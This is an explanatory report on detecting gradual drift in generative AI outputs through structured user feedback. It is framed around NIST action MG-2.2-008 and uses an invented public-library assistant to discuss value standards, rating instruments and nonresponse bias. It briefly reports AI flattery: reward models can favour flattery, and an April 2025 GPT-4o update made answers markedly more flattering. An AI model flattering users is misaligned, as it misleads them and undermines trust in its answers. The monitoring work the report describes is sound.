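# Using structured feedback to detect gradual drift of generative AI outputs from community and societal values

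## What the task is and what can change

Generative AI systems produce text, images or other content in response to requests. Developers and operators keep changing these systems after release, and a change can shift the accuracy, tone or slant of the outputs too slightly for any single user to notice. One way to detect such a shift is to ask people repeatedly, in the same way each time, what they think of the outputs.

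The task has an official wording. It stands in NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework* (2024), which bears the subtitle *Generative Artificial Intelligence Profile* and the number AI 600-1. NIST is the National Institute of Standards and Technology, the US federal agency for measurement and technical standards, and the Profile is its list of risks particular to generative AI, with suggested actions against them. Action MG-2.2-008 is to use structured feedback mechanisms to gather users' input about AI-generated content and so "detect subtle shifts in quality or alignment with community and societal values". (MG stands for Manage, one of four functions into which NIST sorts the work, and 2.2 for the heading about sustaining the value of systems already in use.)

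The action consists of that one sentence. NIST doesn't specify a method, a sample size, or how large a shift must be to count. NIST wrote the Profile for voluntary use, so nobody is required to follow the action.

In this report, structured feedback means judgements that an organisation collects from a known group on a schedule, using the same questions each time, so that it can compare the results over time. Drift means a gradual change in what a system tends to produce, measured against a fixed earlier baseline.

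Other actions in the Profile cover some of what MG-2.2-008 leaves out. NIST suggests that organisations compare outputs with principles written beforehand (MG-2.2-001), define the groups whose feedback they want (MS-1.3-001), check that participants represent the people who use the system in practice (MP-1.2-002), and have people other than the model's developers run the exercise (MS-1.3-003). MS-2.13-001 adds estimates of the bias and variance in human feedback, and evidence of construct validity, the degree to which a score measures what it is meant to measure, though NIST framed that action around tests before release. Under MS-4.2-005, organisations document how they used the results of public feedback in decisions to launch, monitor or retire a system. Together, these actions give a reasonable outline of a programme, but organisations still have to decide how many people to ask, how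 often, and what to do with the answers.

The web edition of the parent document, NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)*, first published in 2023, now opens with a notice that a new version is in progress. In its AI Action Plan of July 2025, the White House told NIST to remove references to misinformation, to diversity, equity and inclusion, and to climate change. No revised text of the framework or the Profile appears to have been published by early October 2026. MG-2.2-008 mentions none of the three subjects, but one of its two NIST risk labels is "Harmful Bias and Homogenization", so it may not survive in its present form. NIST's *Super intelligence* (2017), a topic page last changed on 30 September 2026, uses the administration's new term for AI but still lists the framework under its old title.

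### How a service changes under an unchanged name

A large language model, the kind of generative model behind most chatbots, is a program whose behaviour depends on a very large set of numbers called weights. In the first stage of training, the model predicts each next word or word fragment in an enormous body of text, and the developer's software adjusts the weights to make the one that actually came next slightly more probable. The resulting model can continue any text plausibly, but it is not yet a good assistant.

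After a model's initial training, developers fine-tune it on examples of good answers, and many then use reinforcement learning from human feedback. Usually, people compare pairs of answers to the same request and choose the better one, and the developer trains a second model to predict those choices. This second model gives each answer a score, called the reward signal, and training adjusts the main model's weights to make higher-scoring answers more likely. Any quality the judges favoured can raise the score, including qualities nobody meant to reward, such as length or flattery. Because the same weights produce every answer, training aimed at one fault can also change answers on unrelated subjects.

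A model's weights do not change between rounds of training, but the other parts of a service are easier to alter. A system prompt is a standing instruction in ordinary language that the operator places before every conversation, usually out of the user's sight. It might tell the model to answer briefly, cite the catalogue, or give no medical advice. An employee can rewrite it in a minute, which can change how the assistant responds to the next user. Filters block some requests or replies. Many services also search a collection of documents and add the results to the model's input along with the question.

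A model can change while keeping the same name. In April 2025, an update to GPT-4o, then the standard model in OpenAI's ChatGPT, made its answers markedly more flattering, but the name stayed the same. A buyer who gets a model through a reseller sees even less, because the reseller may add its own system prompt and filters to another company's model. NIST therefore suggests keeping an inventory that includes the versions of the underlying models (GV-1.6-003) and writing vendor contracts that account for fine-tuning, drift and decay (GV-6.2-007).

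The city public library used as an example in this report is invented, as are all figures about it. The library runs an assistant on its website that holds 100,000 conversations a week. People use it to find books, get help with homework and official forms, and ask about contested questions, from local planning disputes to religion. The library rents the model from a vendor, writes its own system prompt and connects the assistant to its catalogue. The library wants the assistant to be accurate and, on contested questions, to point readers to more than one side, as its librarians do.

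Suppose that 3,000 of the weekly conversations touch a contested question, and that the assistant offers only one side in 300 of them. After a year of small updates, that number has risen to 600. No patron can see the change, because each one-sided answer is polite, usable and would have been unremarkable the year before. Detecting the increase requires comparing many answers across time.

### Five things that can move a feedback score

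The library puts thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons under each reply and finds that approval has fallen from 84% to 78%. At least five things could have caused the drop.

1. The model. The vendor has retrained it or put another in its place.
2. The software around the model. The library has shortened the system prompt, say, or a fault in the catalogue connection has dropped the local history collection.
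3. The mix of users and requests. Suppose 90% of people approve of answers about books and 60% approve of answers about official forms. With forms at a fifth of the traffic, overall approval is 84%. If a new benefits scheme doubles that share to two fifths, approval falls to 78%, and every answer is as good as before.
4. The judges' standards. Patrons who use a better assistant at work come to expect more of this one. Facts move as well: last year's correct answer about a benefit is this year's mistake, though the words are the same.
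5. The way the library asks. "Was this helpful?" and "Is this answer correct?" draw different votes, and so does a button that moves from the foot of the page to a place right under the reply, where people with milder opinions start to press it.

Only the first two are drift in the outputs. The library cannot tell from the 78% which of the five is responsible, and depending on the cause, it might need to complain to the vendor, repair the prompt, give staff more time for forms, or do nothing. The figure also varies by chance, because a different handful of people votes each week and a model can give different answers to the same request.

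The fourth item matters because MG-2.2-008 is about alignment with community values, which can change when either the outputs or the values change. If a town's views on a subject change and the assistant's answers do not, the answers will fit those views less well even though the assistant has not drifted. The library would want to know both that the fit had worsened and that its vendor had done nothing wrong.

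### What practitioners told NIST

NIST returned to the monitoring of deployed systems in March 2026 with *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (AI 800-4; Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026). The agency's Center for AI Standards and Innovation held three workshops for it in April and May 2025, with experts from more than ten federal agencies and about 200 from universities and industry. The team also expanded a literature review from 23 papers to 87 by following citations, then sorted excerpts from the workshops and papers into six kinds of monitoring and a list of obstacles. AI 800-4 uses "gap" for a subject that has had too little attention and "barrier" for a known obstacle to good monitoring, and acknowledges that the two overlap.

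Much of MG-2.2-008 appears on that list. The barriers include detecting drift and the overhead of following a system over a long period. Establishing baselines, and the thresholds at which a deviation should trigger a review, is a gap. On the human side, Rao and colleagues count the effort of collecting user feedback as a barrier, and the gaps include poor knowledge of who the users are and too little research on feedback loops between people and AI systems. One workshop participant wanted a way to document "interpretive drift", meaning how people change their behaviour through using these systems. That belongs with the third and fourth items above, as does part of what the technical literature calls data drift. Data drift is a change in the data that reach a system, and it can happen without any change to the system itself.

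Feedback loops make drift harder to measure. Suppose the library's vendor trains the system on patrons' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The ratings then shape the answers, the answers shape what patrons ask for and expect, and the next ratings come from people the system has already influenced. A rising score could mean that the answers are better, or only that they are more likely to get a thumbs-up. One participant asked how a tighter loop between monitoring and intervention would affect the monitoring of drift, but the report does not answer the question.

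Another participant expected people to ignore automated requests for feedback such as pop-up surveys, or only unhappy people to respond. That is a plausible worry and a common one, but it is a remark from a workshop, which NIST's staff took down in near-verbatim notes; nobody there measured response rates. The document as a whole is evidence of what practitioners find difficult. How large each difficulty is would take other studies to establish. Guidance on slow change does not seem to be close, either. The monitoring work in NIST's latest plans, as described in MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map*, concerns incidents: attacks, malfunctions and harmful actions. (The centre now goes by the name Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence.)

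### The channels that governments ask for

The methods remain unsettled, but governments have begun to ask for feedback channels. *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (Vought, 2025) sets terms for US federal agencies that buy large language models. Russell Vought directs the Office of Management and Budget, the White House office that oversees agency spending and purchasing. His memorandum, M-26-04 of 11 December 2025, carries out an executive order with two principles for such models, truth-seeking and ideological neutrality. Agencies had until 11 March 2026 to update their purchasing policies, which must include a process for staff to report outputs that violate the principles. The memorandum lapses after two years unless the office decides otherwise.

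An agency must request certain minimum items from a vendor, including a way for end users to send feedback on such outputs. Vought allows "a general inbox" to meet this requirement. An agency can also ask for the vendor's own bias evaluations, the system prompts, and any filters or fine-tuning that a reseller has added. In a footnote, he also asks agencies to consider requiring new disclosures when a vendor adds new features or components to the model under contract, which is more directly relevant to drift than the inbox is.

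An inbox can bring in a failure that nobody had thought to test for, and one message about a dangerous answer is reason enough to act, but complaint counts do not reliably show whether failures are becoming more common. The number of complaints in a week is the number of conversations, times the share that go wrong, times the share of those whose users write in. The library knows the number of conversations and the number of complaints, but it cannot separate the two shares. If 2% of its 100,000 conversations go wrong and one affected patron in 50 writes, 40 messages arrive. If the failure rate then rises by half, to 3%, but patrons grow tired of writing and only one in 75 does, the library still receives 40 messages. The inbox is even less likely to pick up the 600 one-sided answers, because most of the patrons who received them do not know that there is anything to report.

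The State of Oregon's *User Feedback* (2026), a two-page rule issued in June 2026 as part of the state's policy on responsible AI use, recommends that AI systems built or configured by an agency measure satisfaction on each use, for both employees and the public. The recommended form has a thumbs-up and a thumbs-down. A thumbs-down opens a choice of reasons (wrong, incomplete, unsafe, unclear, other), a free-text box, room for screenshots and an optional email address. The form should appear after the output, prominently enough to draw a reasonably high response rate. A person should read the feedback, and the product owner should sort it by severity and use it to make corrections. The rule's only requirement is that users of higher-risk systems can escalate a problem to a human.

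With votes in both directions, the library could at least calculate a weekly approval rate, which it could not do from complaints alone. The Oregon rule does not include this step, and it sets no baseline, makes no comparison between periods, and does not require anyone to record which version of the system a vote refers to. The State of Oregon describes feedback as an early-warning radar for finding issues and their scope, and the procedure fits that purpose because someone reports a fault and someone repairs it. Its list of reasons is also designed for reporting faults. A patron who thinks an answer is accurate and clear but unfair to one side of a dispute would have to tick "other".

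## Deciding which values, and whose, to measure

Before the library can offer patrons a better option than "other", it has to decide what counts as a fair answer. NIST's MG-2.2-008 refers to "community and societal values" without listing any, so an organisation must choose a reference standard, meaning the written principles, measured opinions or deliberated judgements with which it compares the outputs. The choice matters because the same answer can meet one standard and breach another.

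### Shared words, different meanings

Nobody can score an output against "societal values" directly, because no society holds a single set of them. People disagree outright about some values, use the same word for different things, and may rank the values they share differently. Two patrons might both want the assistant to be truthful and kind but disagree about what it should tell a widow who asks whether an earlier diagnosis would have saved her husband.

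The PRISM dataset combines a survey of 1,500 people in 75 countries with their conversations with language models. *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale, 2026) analysed the answers to one open question, which asked people to imagine instructing an AI model how to behave and to describe in two to five sentences what they did and did not want. One researcher sorted every answer by the values it mentioned, using a list adapted from a psychological theory of basic human values, and marked each mention as a request, a rejection or mixed. A second person independently sorted a tenth of the answers, and a language model sorted them all for comparison.

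Truthfulness was the most requested value, named by 49% of respondents, while no other value passed 23%. But these respondents did not all want the same thing. Most wrote only a word or two, such as "factual" or "accurate". Among those who wrote more, some wanted all sides of a question so that they could decide for themselves, some wanted cited sources and expert consensus, and a smaller group wanted peer-reviewed or fact-checked claims. Others wanted knowledge that is unpopular or politically incorrect. A reply that gives the medical consensus on vaccines, with references, would satisfy someone who wants sources and expert consensus but disappoint someone who wants unpopular knowledge. In one PRISM conversation, a user asked about the safety of COVID vaccines and took the factually correct replies for propaganda.

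Respondents disagreed about how human a model should seem. About 15% raised the subject; of those, 57% wanted a human-like manner, 33% rejected it and the rest were mixed. Guardrails, the rules and refusals that developers build into a model, came up in 11% of answers, with 65% of that group in favour and 23% against. An average rating would hide these disagreements. If half the library's patrons love a chatty assistant and half can't stand it, their ratings could average three out of five even though no patron feels neutral about it.

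These percentages count mentions, so they are a poor guide to how many people support a value. Answers averaged only 40 words, and leaving out truthfulness did not mean a respondent wanted lies. All the respondents were English-speaking crowdworkers. The two human coders also agreed only moderately on which values a sentence mentioned, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.49 (0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is complete agreement). If people who are studying values closely disagree this much, ordinary raters need a much more precise question than "Does this answer reflect our values?"

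### What it would mean to fit a divided public

Research on pluralistic alignment, which concerns AI systems that serve people who disagree, distinguishes three aims. Under Overton pluralism, a single reply presents the whole range of reasonable views. A system with steerable pluralism can faithfully take up a particular viewpoint when asked. Under distributional pluralism, the system expresses each view, across many replies, about as often as a given population holds it.

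Suppose 70% of the town's residents want shops to open on Sundays and 30% do not, and a patron asks the assistant whether they should. A reply that sets out both cases passes the Overton test. But if every patron gets that reply, the assistant fails the distributional test because it never takes either position. An assistant that argued for opening in 70% of conversations and against it in the other 30% would pass the distributional test, but each reply would fail the Overton test. Now suppose the patron asks how a strict Sabbath-keeper would argue the point. A reply that sets out both cases would fail the steerable test because the patron asked for only one of them.

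The librarians point readers to more than one side, so Overton pluralism is the natural aim for contested questions, with steerable pluralism for patrons who ask for a particular view. Distributional pluralism suits a researcher who wants a model to imitate a population, but it suits the library badly because each patron usually sees one reply, and three in ten would get only the minority's case. One difficulty with the Overton test is that somebody must decide which views are reasonable enough to include.

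### Written principles as the standard

A model specification is a document in which a developer sets out how its models should behave. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) gives the main argument for publishing one, which is that a clear public target lets people tell whether a behaviour is a fault or a deliberate choice, and gives them something stable to criticise. A written text also helps with detecting drift, because the library can keep a dated copy and score this year's and next year's outputs against the same sentences.

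Not every vendor supplies such a text. In November 2025, the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Behavior Specification Transparency* (2025) listed no detailed specification for the models of Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI, DeepSeek, Z.ai or Alibaba Cloud. The library would need its own principles even with a vendor's specification, because a text such as OpenAI's Model Spec covers the model and not the whole product, and contains many defaults that an operator may override.

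A specification is also a poor description of present behaviour. OpenAI usually writes its Model Spec to be up to three months ahead of what its models do, and training can lag behind the text or produce behaviour that conflicts with it. A breach found on the first day of monitoring is therefore a fault rather than drift. Revising a specification can create an apparent trend. OpenAI charts how well its successive models comply with the Model Spec, and acknowledges that what it considers a small part of the improvement comes from judging older models by newer rules. The library could have the same problem if it replaced its principles every spring.

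General principles also need interpretation. Caputo (2026), in *Alignment as Jurisprudence*, compares models with judges, who work out what a rule means by applying it case by case. The principle "Present more than one side" does not settle whether an answer about evolution must include creationism. Two raters who disagree on that will score the same answer differently. The library can reduce such disagreement by keeping a file of example replies, each with a ruling and the reason for it.

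A standard also depends on who writes its principles. In Constitutional AI, a training method that Anthropic introduced, a model judges answers against a written list of principles called a constitution, and its judgements replace many human ratings. Huang, Siddarth and colleagues (2024), in *Collective Constitutional AI*, tried drawing these principles from the public. As *C3AI* (2025) describes the process, members of the public proposed guidelines and voted on them. The researchers used the votes to select guidelines, grouped and rewrote them by hand into principles, and then fine-tuned and evaluated a model. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale point out that only US citizens took part and that four of the researchers turned the public's statements into the final text. *C3AI* adds that nobody had yet investigated how closely such a model follows individual principles in its constitution. Public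 votes can give a standard a better claim to represent the community, but they don't show that the model's outputs meet it.

OpenAI instead asked people to judge replies and compared their judgements with rules it had already written, the Model Spec. For *Collective alignment* (2025), it recruited about 1,000 people in 19 countries, roughly a third of them in the United States and all able to read English. Each person reviewed between five and twenty prompts on subjects where the right behaviour is a matter of opinion, ranking four candidate replies to each prompt and explaining the ranking. OpenAI had a reasoning model, GPT-5 Thinking, rank the same replies by applying the Spec, and then measured how often the two rankings agreed. The participants did not review the Spec itself.

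They agreed about 80% of the time on average. Agreement was high on honesty, fairness and objectivity, and most disagreements were about political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories. OpenAI used these disagreements to propose changes, partly with an automated procedure and partly by having a researcher read the responses as a whole. After internal review, it adopted some changes, deferred others and set others aside. According to LLMBase's *OpenAI Collective Alignment Model Spec Update* (2025), a report on an AI news site, the company updated its guidelines on political content but did not adopt proposals on tailored political content or erotica.

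The 80% figure is weaker evidence of public approval than it looks. It measures participants' agreement with one model's reading of the Spec, and OpenAI acknowledges that earlier training on human preferences probably influenced that reading. The company also chose the prompts and did not take the final proposals back to the participants. Still, the exercise located the disagreements, and the library could do the same. It could have patrons rank a few replies on each contested subject, then focus on the subjects where their rankings depart from the library's principles.

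### Measured opinion as the standard

Researchers can also skip the written rules and compare a system's answers with survey results. They put a multiple-choice question to the system many times, count how often it gives each answer, and compare those shares with the shares among people. A simple measure of the gap is the total variation distance, which adds up the differences between the shares and halves the sum:

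$$d(p,q)=\frac{1}{2}\sum_i |p_i-q_i|$$

Here $p_i$ is the share of people who choose answer $i$, and $q_i$ is the system's share. The distance is 0 when the two match exactly and 1 when they have no answer in common. Take an invented question, whether religious groups should be able to book library rooms for worship:

| | Agree | Neither | Disagree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Residents | 50% | 20% | 30% |
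| Assistant, last year | 55% | 20% | 25% |
| Assistant, this year | 70% | 20% | 10% |

Last year's distance was half of 5 + 0 + 5 points, or 0.05. This year's is half of 20 + 0 + 20 points, or 0.20, so a fifth of the assistant's answers would have to change for it to match the residents. If the residents' row comes from the same survey both times, the increase comes from the assistant or from chance.

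Total variation ignores the order of the answers. If the assistant had said "agree" 50% of the time, "neither" 40% and "disagree" 10%, the distance would still be 0.20, even though the misplaced answers would be only one step from where they belong instead of two. The Wasserstein distance accounts for this by multiplying the share of answers that must move by how far they must move. On a scale from 0 to 1, it is 0.20 for the assistant in the table and 0.10 for this milder case.

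Both measures treat each question separately, so they don't detect differences in how people combine their answers. Suppose half the residents support only room bookings and the other half support only Sunday opening. An assistant that answers yes to each question half the time, independently, would match the residents' results on both questions. But a quarter of its pairs of answers would be yes to both and a quarter would be no to both, and no resident holds either combination of views.

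In January 2026, Williams, Weeber and colleagues tested for this kind of mismatch in *Beyond Marginal Distributions*. (A marginal distribution is the distribution of answers to one question taken alone.) They used 193 questions from the World Values Survey, an international study of social, political and religious attitudes, and ten groups, including Germans, women and conservatives. They tested a small language model, phi-3, in three forms: unmodified, instructed to answer as a member of one of the groups, and given extra training on Reddit posts from each group. The trained version, called OpinionGPT, came closer to people's answers than the unmodified model for every group, and closer than the instructed version for eight of the ten.

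The order reversed when Williams and colleagues checked how questions moved together across the groups, for example whether groups that put more weight on family also put more on authority. They correlated the human pattern with each model's, where 1 means the same pattern and 0 means no resemblance. Two random halves of the human data scored 0.999, while the instructed model scored 0.158 and OpinionGPT 0.090. With the questions pooled into twelve topics, the instructed model rose to 0.240 and OpinionGPT fell to about zero. We can't infer from one small model, tested in English, how the much larger models behind current assistants would score, but the weakness in question-by-question matching is arithmetic and applies to all of them.

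Comparing the assistant's answers with residents' measured opinions relies on numbers from residents instead of staff, and anyone can repeat the calculation. But what people believe about a subject is not the same as how they want a library to answer questions about it. If 60% of residents believed a false rumour about a local mosque, an assistant that matched them would have to spread it. A multiple-choice test may also fail to reveal how the assistant behaves in open conversation. The library would learn more by asking residents whether they want one view or several, whether they want sources, and when they would accept a refusal. It could then write the results into its principles.

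### Judgement after deliberation

People who answer a survey or rank replies seldom have to give up one thing they value for another. They can ask for an assistant that is both warm and accurate, for example. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale cite research in which making a model warmer made it less accurate, and they recommend asking people about specific values while telling them about such trade-offs. Participants in OpenAI's exercise judged each behaviour in isolation, and OpenAI similarly concluded that better methods would give them more context and more time to deliberate.

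In a deliberative exercise, an organiser recruits a small group, briefs its members, lets them question people who hold opposing views, and records what they conclude and why. The reasons help raters judge cases the group never discussed. But whoever writes the briefing can bias the result, and forty people are a small sample of a town. After two weekends of discussion, they also differ from the patrons who will rate the assistant, so an answer that meets their considered judgement may still annoy most users. There is also no direct evidence of what deliberation would have changed in OpenAI's case, because the company collected only individual preferences.

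Because deliberation is expensive, the library should save it for the few questions on which its patrons' rankings conflict most, such as whether to include creationism. It can settle those with a small group, survey residents on the broader choices, and put both results into a short set of written principles. Raters would then score outputs against the principles, because they are the only one of the three standards that raters can apply to a single ordinary reply at modest cost.

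### From a value to a question

"Respect for religious difference" might be one of those principles, but a rater cannot score it until the library names the community whose judgement it wants. This could include patrons who use the assistant, residents who pay for it, and members of the religions it describes, whether they use it or not. Staff and vendors are a poor substitute. Loakman and Lin (2026), in *Do as I Say, Not as You Do*, surveyed 76 AI practitioners and 212 members of the public, and found that 90% of the public but 64% of practitioners opposed training on copyrighted material without explicit consent. They recruited through email lists and social media, so the true gap may be larger or smaller, and the question concerned AI policy rather than outputs. Still, a gap of that size is reason enough not to let a project team answer for its users.

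The library next has to define respect. Respect is a construct, which *Branching Out* (2025), a paper on AI measurement, defines as an abstract concept that someone chooses or creates to explain a phenomenon. It could mean politeness, accuracy, equal treatment or a refusal to criticise any faith. The library rejects the last meaning because a library also has to supply criticism and history. It decides that the assistant shows respect when it describes religious and non-religious outlooks in terms their followers would recognise, does not rule on which is true, and treats similar questions about different outlooks alike.

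From the definition the library writes down signs that a person could observe in a reply, then drafts one item for each:

| Sign | Who judges | Item | Possible answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recognition | People who hold the outlook described | "Is this a fair description of what people who share your outlook believe or do?" | Yes, partly, no, can't tell |
| No ruling on truth | Trained raters | "Does the reply take a side on whether a religious belief is true?" | Yes (mark the sentence), no |
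| Equal treatment | Trained raters, who see replies to the same request about two outlooks, in random order | "Does one reply treat its subject more favourably than the other?" | First, second, neither |

The third item needs pairs of replies because no single reply can reveal unequal treatment. For example, the assistant might politely decline to joke about one religion but write a joke about another, and each reply would look acceptable on its own.

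Draft questions need a trial with people from each group that will use them. The simplest check is to ask participants to put the question in their own words and explain their answer. Suppose the library had first drafted "Is this reply respectful?" and tried it on twelve people. Five judged politeness, four looked for an absence of criticism, and three judged accuracy. A score from that question would combine three different judgments in unknown proportions, and it could change simply because different people did the rating. Loakman and Lin revised their wording after a pilot with four people. A pilot that small can catch a confusing sentence, but it can hardly show whether Catholics, Muslims and atheists understand a question in the same way.

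This is the problem of construct validity. The term also depends on the use to which someone puts a score: NIST notes that validity depends on the context and the claim as well as the measuring instrument. The recognition item might support a claim that Sikh residents accept what the assistant writes about Sikhism, and would be no evidence that the town is satisfied with the assistant. NIST also advises organisations, in guidance that EPIC's *Framing the Risk Management Framework* reproduces, to document the assumptions that connect a proxy, the thing they actually measure, to the concept behind it. (EPIC is the Electronic Privacy Information Center, a US research and advocacy group.)

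MS-2.13-001 adds the last step, a measurement error model for each metric. This model estimates how far recorded scores differ from the true value because of bias, which is consistent error in one direction, and random variation. The library can build one for an assistant already in use by having raters score a mix of sound replies and replies containing a fault the library planted.

Suppose the raters catch 80% of the planted cases of taking sides and wrongly flag 5% of the sound replies. If 10% of real replies have the fault, the raters will flag 12.5% of all replies, with 8 points from correct flags and 4.5 from false alarms. If the fault doubles to 20% of replies, they will flag 20%, with 16 points from correct flags and 4 from false alarms. The flagged share therefore rises by only 60% when the fault doubles. The library can recover the true share by subtracting the 5% false-alarm rate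 from the flagged share and dividing by 0.75, the difference between the two rates. This correction works only while the rates stay the same, so the library should record when it measured them and with which raters.

The library should also report the three items separately. *Branching Out* proposes measurement trees, which show a general score at the top and the scores that produced it below. If 90% of replies pass each item one year, and 96%, 96% and 78% pass the next, the average is 90% both times, even though equal treatment, the third item, has become much worse. NIST's *Measure*, a guide to putting the framework into practice, suggests documenting which risks an organisation decides not to measure, and why. That record would include the library's decision not to count criticism of religion as disrespect.

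### The objection that every standard is political

That decision will anger some residents, who could fairly object that the library has only moved a political dispute into a questionnaire. Whoever chooses the community and the definition also decides what counts as drift. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale agree that alignment is a political problem, and argue that principles should therefore be chosen fairly and democratically. A promise of neutrality would not end the dispute. Among their respondents who asked for unbiased models, some complained of a "white male eurocentric viewpoint" and others of a "woke/liberal" one.

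If the library left the standard unstated, the choice would still be political, but the vendor would make it through training, or the patrons who happen to press the buttons would. When the library publishes its definition, a resident can point to the sentence she objects to, propose another, and ask who has the authority to change it. OpenAI makes much the same argument for its Model Spec. The strength of the argument depends on the procedure for making changes, and in OpenAI's public input exercise the company itself decided which proposals to adopt. A vote would have its own risk. Caputo observes that public principles are easier to debate, but that the majority still chooses them. A congregation of sixty people could lose every vote on how the assistant describes its faith, which is a good reason for people who share the outlook to judge the recognition item and for the library to report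 their answers separately.

A stated standard also lets the library test how much the dispute matters. If it has stored the assistant's old replies, it can rescore them under the critic's definition. Suppose breaches have risen from 4% to 9% under the library's definition and from 12% to 18% under hers. The two sides still disagree about how many replies are bad, but both can accept that the assistant has got worse. If breaches had risen under one definition and fallen under the other, the finding of drift would depend on the choice of values, and the library would have to report both results.

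## Collecting feedback inside the product

The library's trained raters can read only a small share of its 100,000 weekly conversations. Patrons see all of them, and the easiest place to ask for their opinion is the page where they have just read a reply. A product can collect explicit feedback, which users give on purpose by pressing a button or answering a question, and implicit feedback, which the organisation infers from behaviour such as rephrasing a request or leaving.

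### What each instrument records

A thumbs-up or thumbs-down takes one click and records that one person liked or disliked something enough to press the button, but not why. In its design guidance for AI products, Microsoft warns that users may not notice such buttons, may not know what the options mean, or may not know which output they are rating. The last problem is a real risk in a chat, where a patron who presses the button under the sixth reply may be judging the whole conversation.

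Few people use feedback buttons. *Reading Between the Lines* (Nam, Salawa and Chandra, 2025) examined nine weeks of logs from a coding assistant that Google built for its own staff. A random sample of 372 regular users held about 6,300 conversations and gave a thumbs-up or thumbs-down in about 120 of them, or 2%. The rate per turn was 0.6%. Library patrons may behave differently from Google engineers, but an operator should expect a rate nearer 1% than 20%.

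A menu of reasons makes a thumbs-down easier to act on. Oregon's menu has no option for unfairness, so the library adds "one-sided". Patrons see the menu only after voting a reply down, so it misses one-sided replies they liked. Adding an option also makes earlier and later counts hard to compare, because patrons will use it for complaints they used to file under "wrong" or "other". The first month's count therefore wouldn't by itself show that replies had become more biased.

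Free-text comments can reveal faults that nobody thought to list on a menu. But they take patrons the most effort, which favours people with time, confidence and good written English, and staff have to sort them before counting anything.

In a side-by-side choice, the assistant shows two replies and the patron picks the better one. This makes it easier to combine judgments from strict and lenient patrons, because each patron applies the same standard to both replies. But the choice is only relative. A patron shown two one-sided replies still picks one, and patrons could split evenly between this month's version and next month's even if both are getting worse. The setting also matters, because people who come to test a model are poor stand-ins for people who come for a benefits form. *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (Liu, Zhang and Choi, 2025) describes conversations collected on Chatbot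 Arena, a public site where people compare answers from anonymous models, as shorter than those in ordinary use, with more edge cases and ill-defined tasks.

Problem reports, like messages to an inbox, are better for catching serious failures than for counting them. NIST suggests evaluating the problematic content that users report and using that feedback in system updates (MG-3.2-004). It also suggests keeping records of reported errors, near-misses and negative impacts (MG-4.3-002). The library should keep problem reports separate from thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings and have someone read the reports daily.

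Patrons decide whether to start giving feedback with all of these instruments except the side-by-side choice. The library can instead pick conversations at random and ask those patrons a short question, which helps because it doesn't rely only on patrons who volunteer.

### How a score moves when the outputs do not

Nonresponse bias is the error that arises when those who answer differ from those who do not. Suppose 90% of the library's conversations satisfy the patron. Satisfied patrons rate 0.8% of their conversations and dissatisfied patrons rate 2% of theirs. Then the library moves the button to a more visible place, and satisfied patrons start to rate 1.2%. (All these figures are invented.)

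| | Thumbs-up | Thumbs-down | Ratings | Positive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old button | 90,000 × 0.8% = 720 | 10,000 × 2% = 200 | 920 | 78.3% |
| New button | 90,000 × 1.2% = 1,080 | 10,000 × 2% = 200 | 1,280 | 84.4% |

The score rises by six points although every reply is as good as before. Moving the button back would lower the score from 84% to 78%, the same drop that worried the library at the start.

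The relation is simple if we write it in odds, the number of positive cases for each negative one:

$$\frac{p}{1-p}=\frac{s}{1-s}\times\frac{r_s}{r_d}$$

Here $p$ is the share of ratings that are positive, $s$ is the true share of satisfied conversations, and $r_s$ and $r_d$ are the rates at which satisfied and dissatisfied patrons respond. The true odds are 9 to 1. With the old button, the ratio of response rates was 0.8/2, or 0.4, so the odds in the ratings were 3.6 to 1, or 78.3% positive. The library observes only the left side of the equation, so it can't tell whether a change came from satisfaction or from the ratio of response rates, and changes in the two can cancel out. If true satisfaction had fallen from 90% to about 86% in the week of the redesign, the score would hardly have moved.

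A jump in the number of ratings, here from 920 to 1,280, is a useful warning sign. FINOS's *Human Feedback Loop for AI Systems*, guidance from an open-source software foundation for the finance industry, recommends tracking participation for this reason. A sustained decline often means people are tired of being asked, and those who still answer may no longer be representative. Even a steady number of ratings doesn't guarantee a representative sample, because people with moderate views tend to stay silent. Microsoft's guidance also warns of this, citing research on online reviews and trading.

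A gradual decline is especially hard to see because patrons with moderate opinions rarely vote. If 30,000 of the 90,000 satisfied conversations delight patrons and are rated 2% of the time, and the other 60,000 leave patrons merely content and are rated 0.2% of the time, they produce 600 plus 120 ratings, the same 720 thumbs-up as before. If 5,000 of the merely adequate conversations then become mildly disappointing and are still rated 0.2% of the time, the share of dissatisfied conversations rises by half, from 10% to 15%. But the buttons collect 710 thumbs-up and 210 thumbs-down, still 920 ratings in all, and the score falls only from 78.3% to 77.2%. MG-2.2-008 calls for organisations to detect this kind of subtle shift.

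Even a large number of ratings can't show on their own whether a model's answers have improved. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, sampled more than 560,000 rated interactions with Claude, Anthropic's assistant, about 43,000 for each full month. The share of thumbs-up was 75.7% in October 2024, fell to 72.8% that December and reached 83.7% in October 2025. With samples that large, chance accounts for less than half a point either way, so the ratings certainly became more positive. But Sharma and colleagues point out that users choose whether to rate, so the ratings may over-represent very good and very bad experiences. The share of rated conversations about software development also fell over the period, and the researchers could not rule out that different kinds of people had started to rate.

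### Asking a random sample

The library now selects 5,000 conversations a week at random, as they begin, and asks one question in each. About 4,500 will be satisfactory and 500 will not. If 20% of the satisfied patrons and 30% of the dissatisfied ones answer, the library gets 900 positive answers and 150 negative ones. That is 85.7% positive, much closer to the true 90% than the result from the buttons. The question reaches people who would never have looked for a button, which narrows the gap in response rates between the two groups. Dissatisfied patrons were two and a half times as likely as satisfied ones to use the old button, but are only one and a half times as likely to answer the question.

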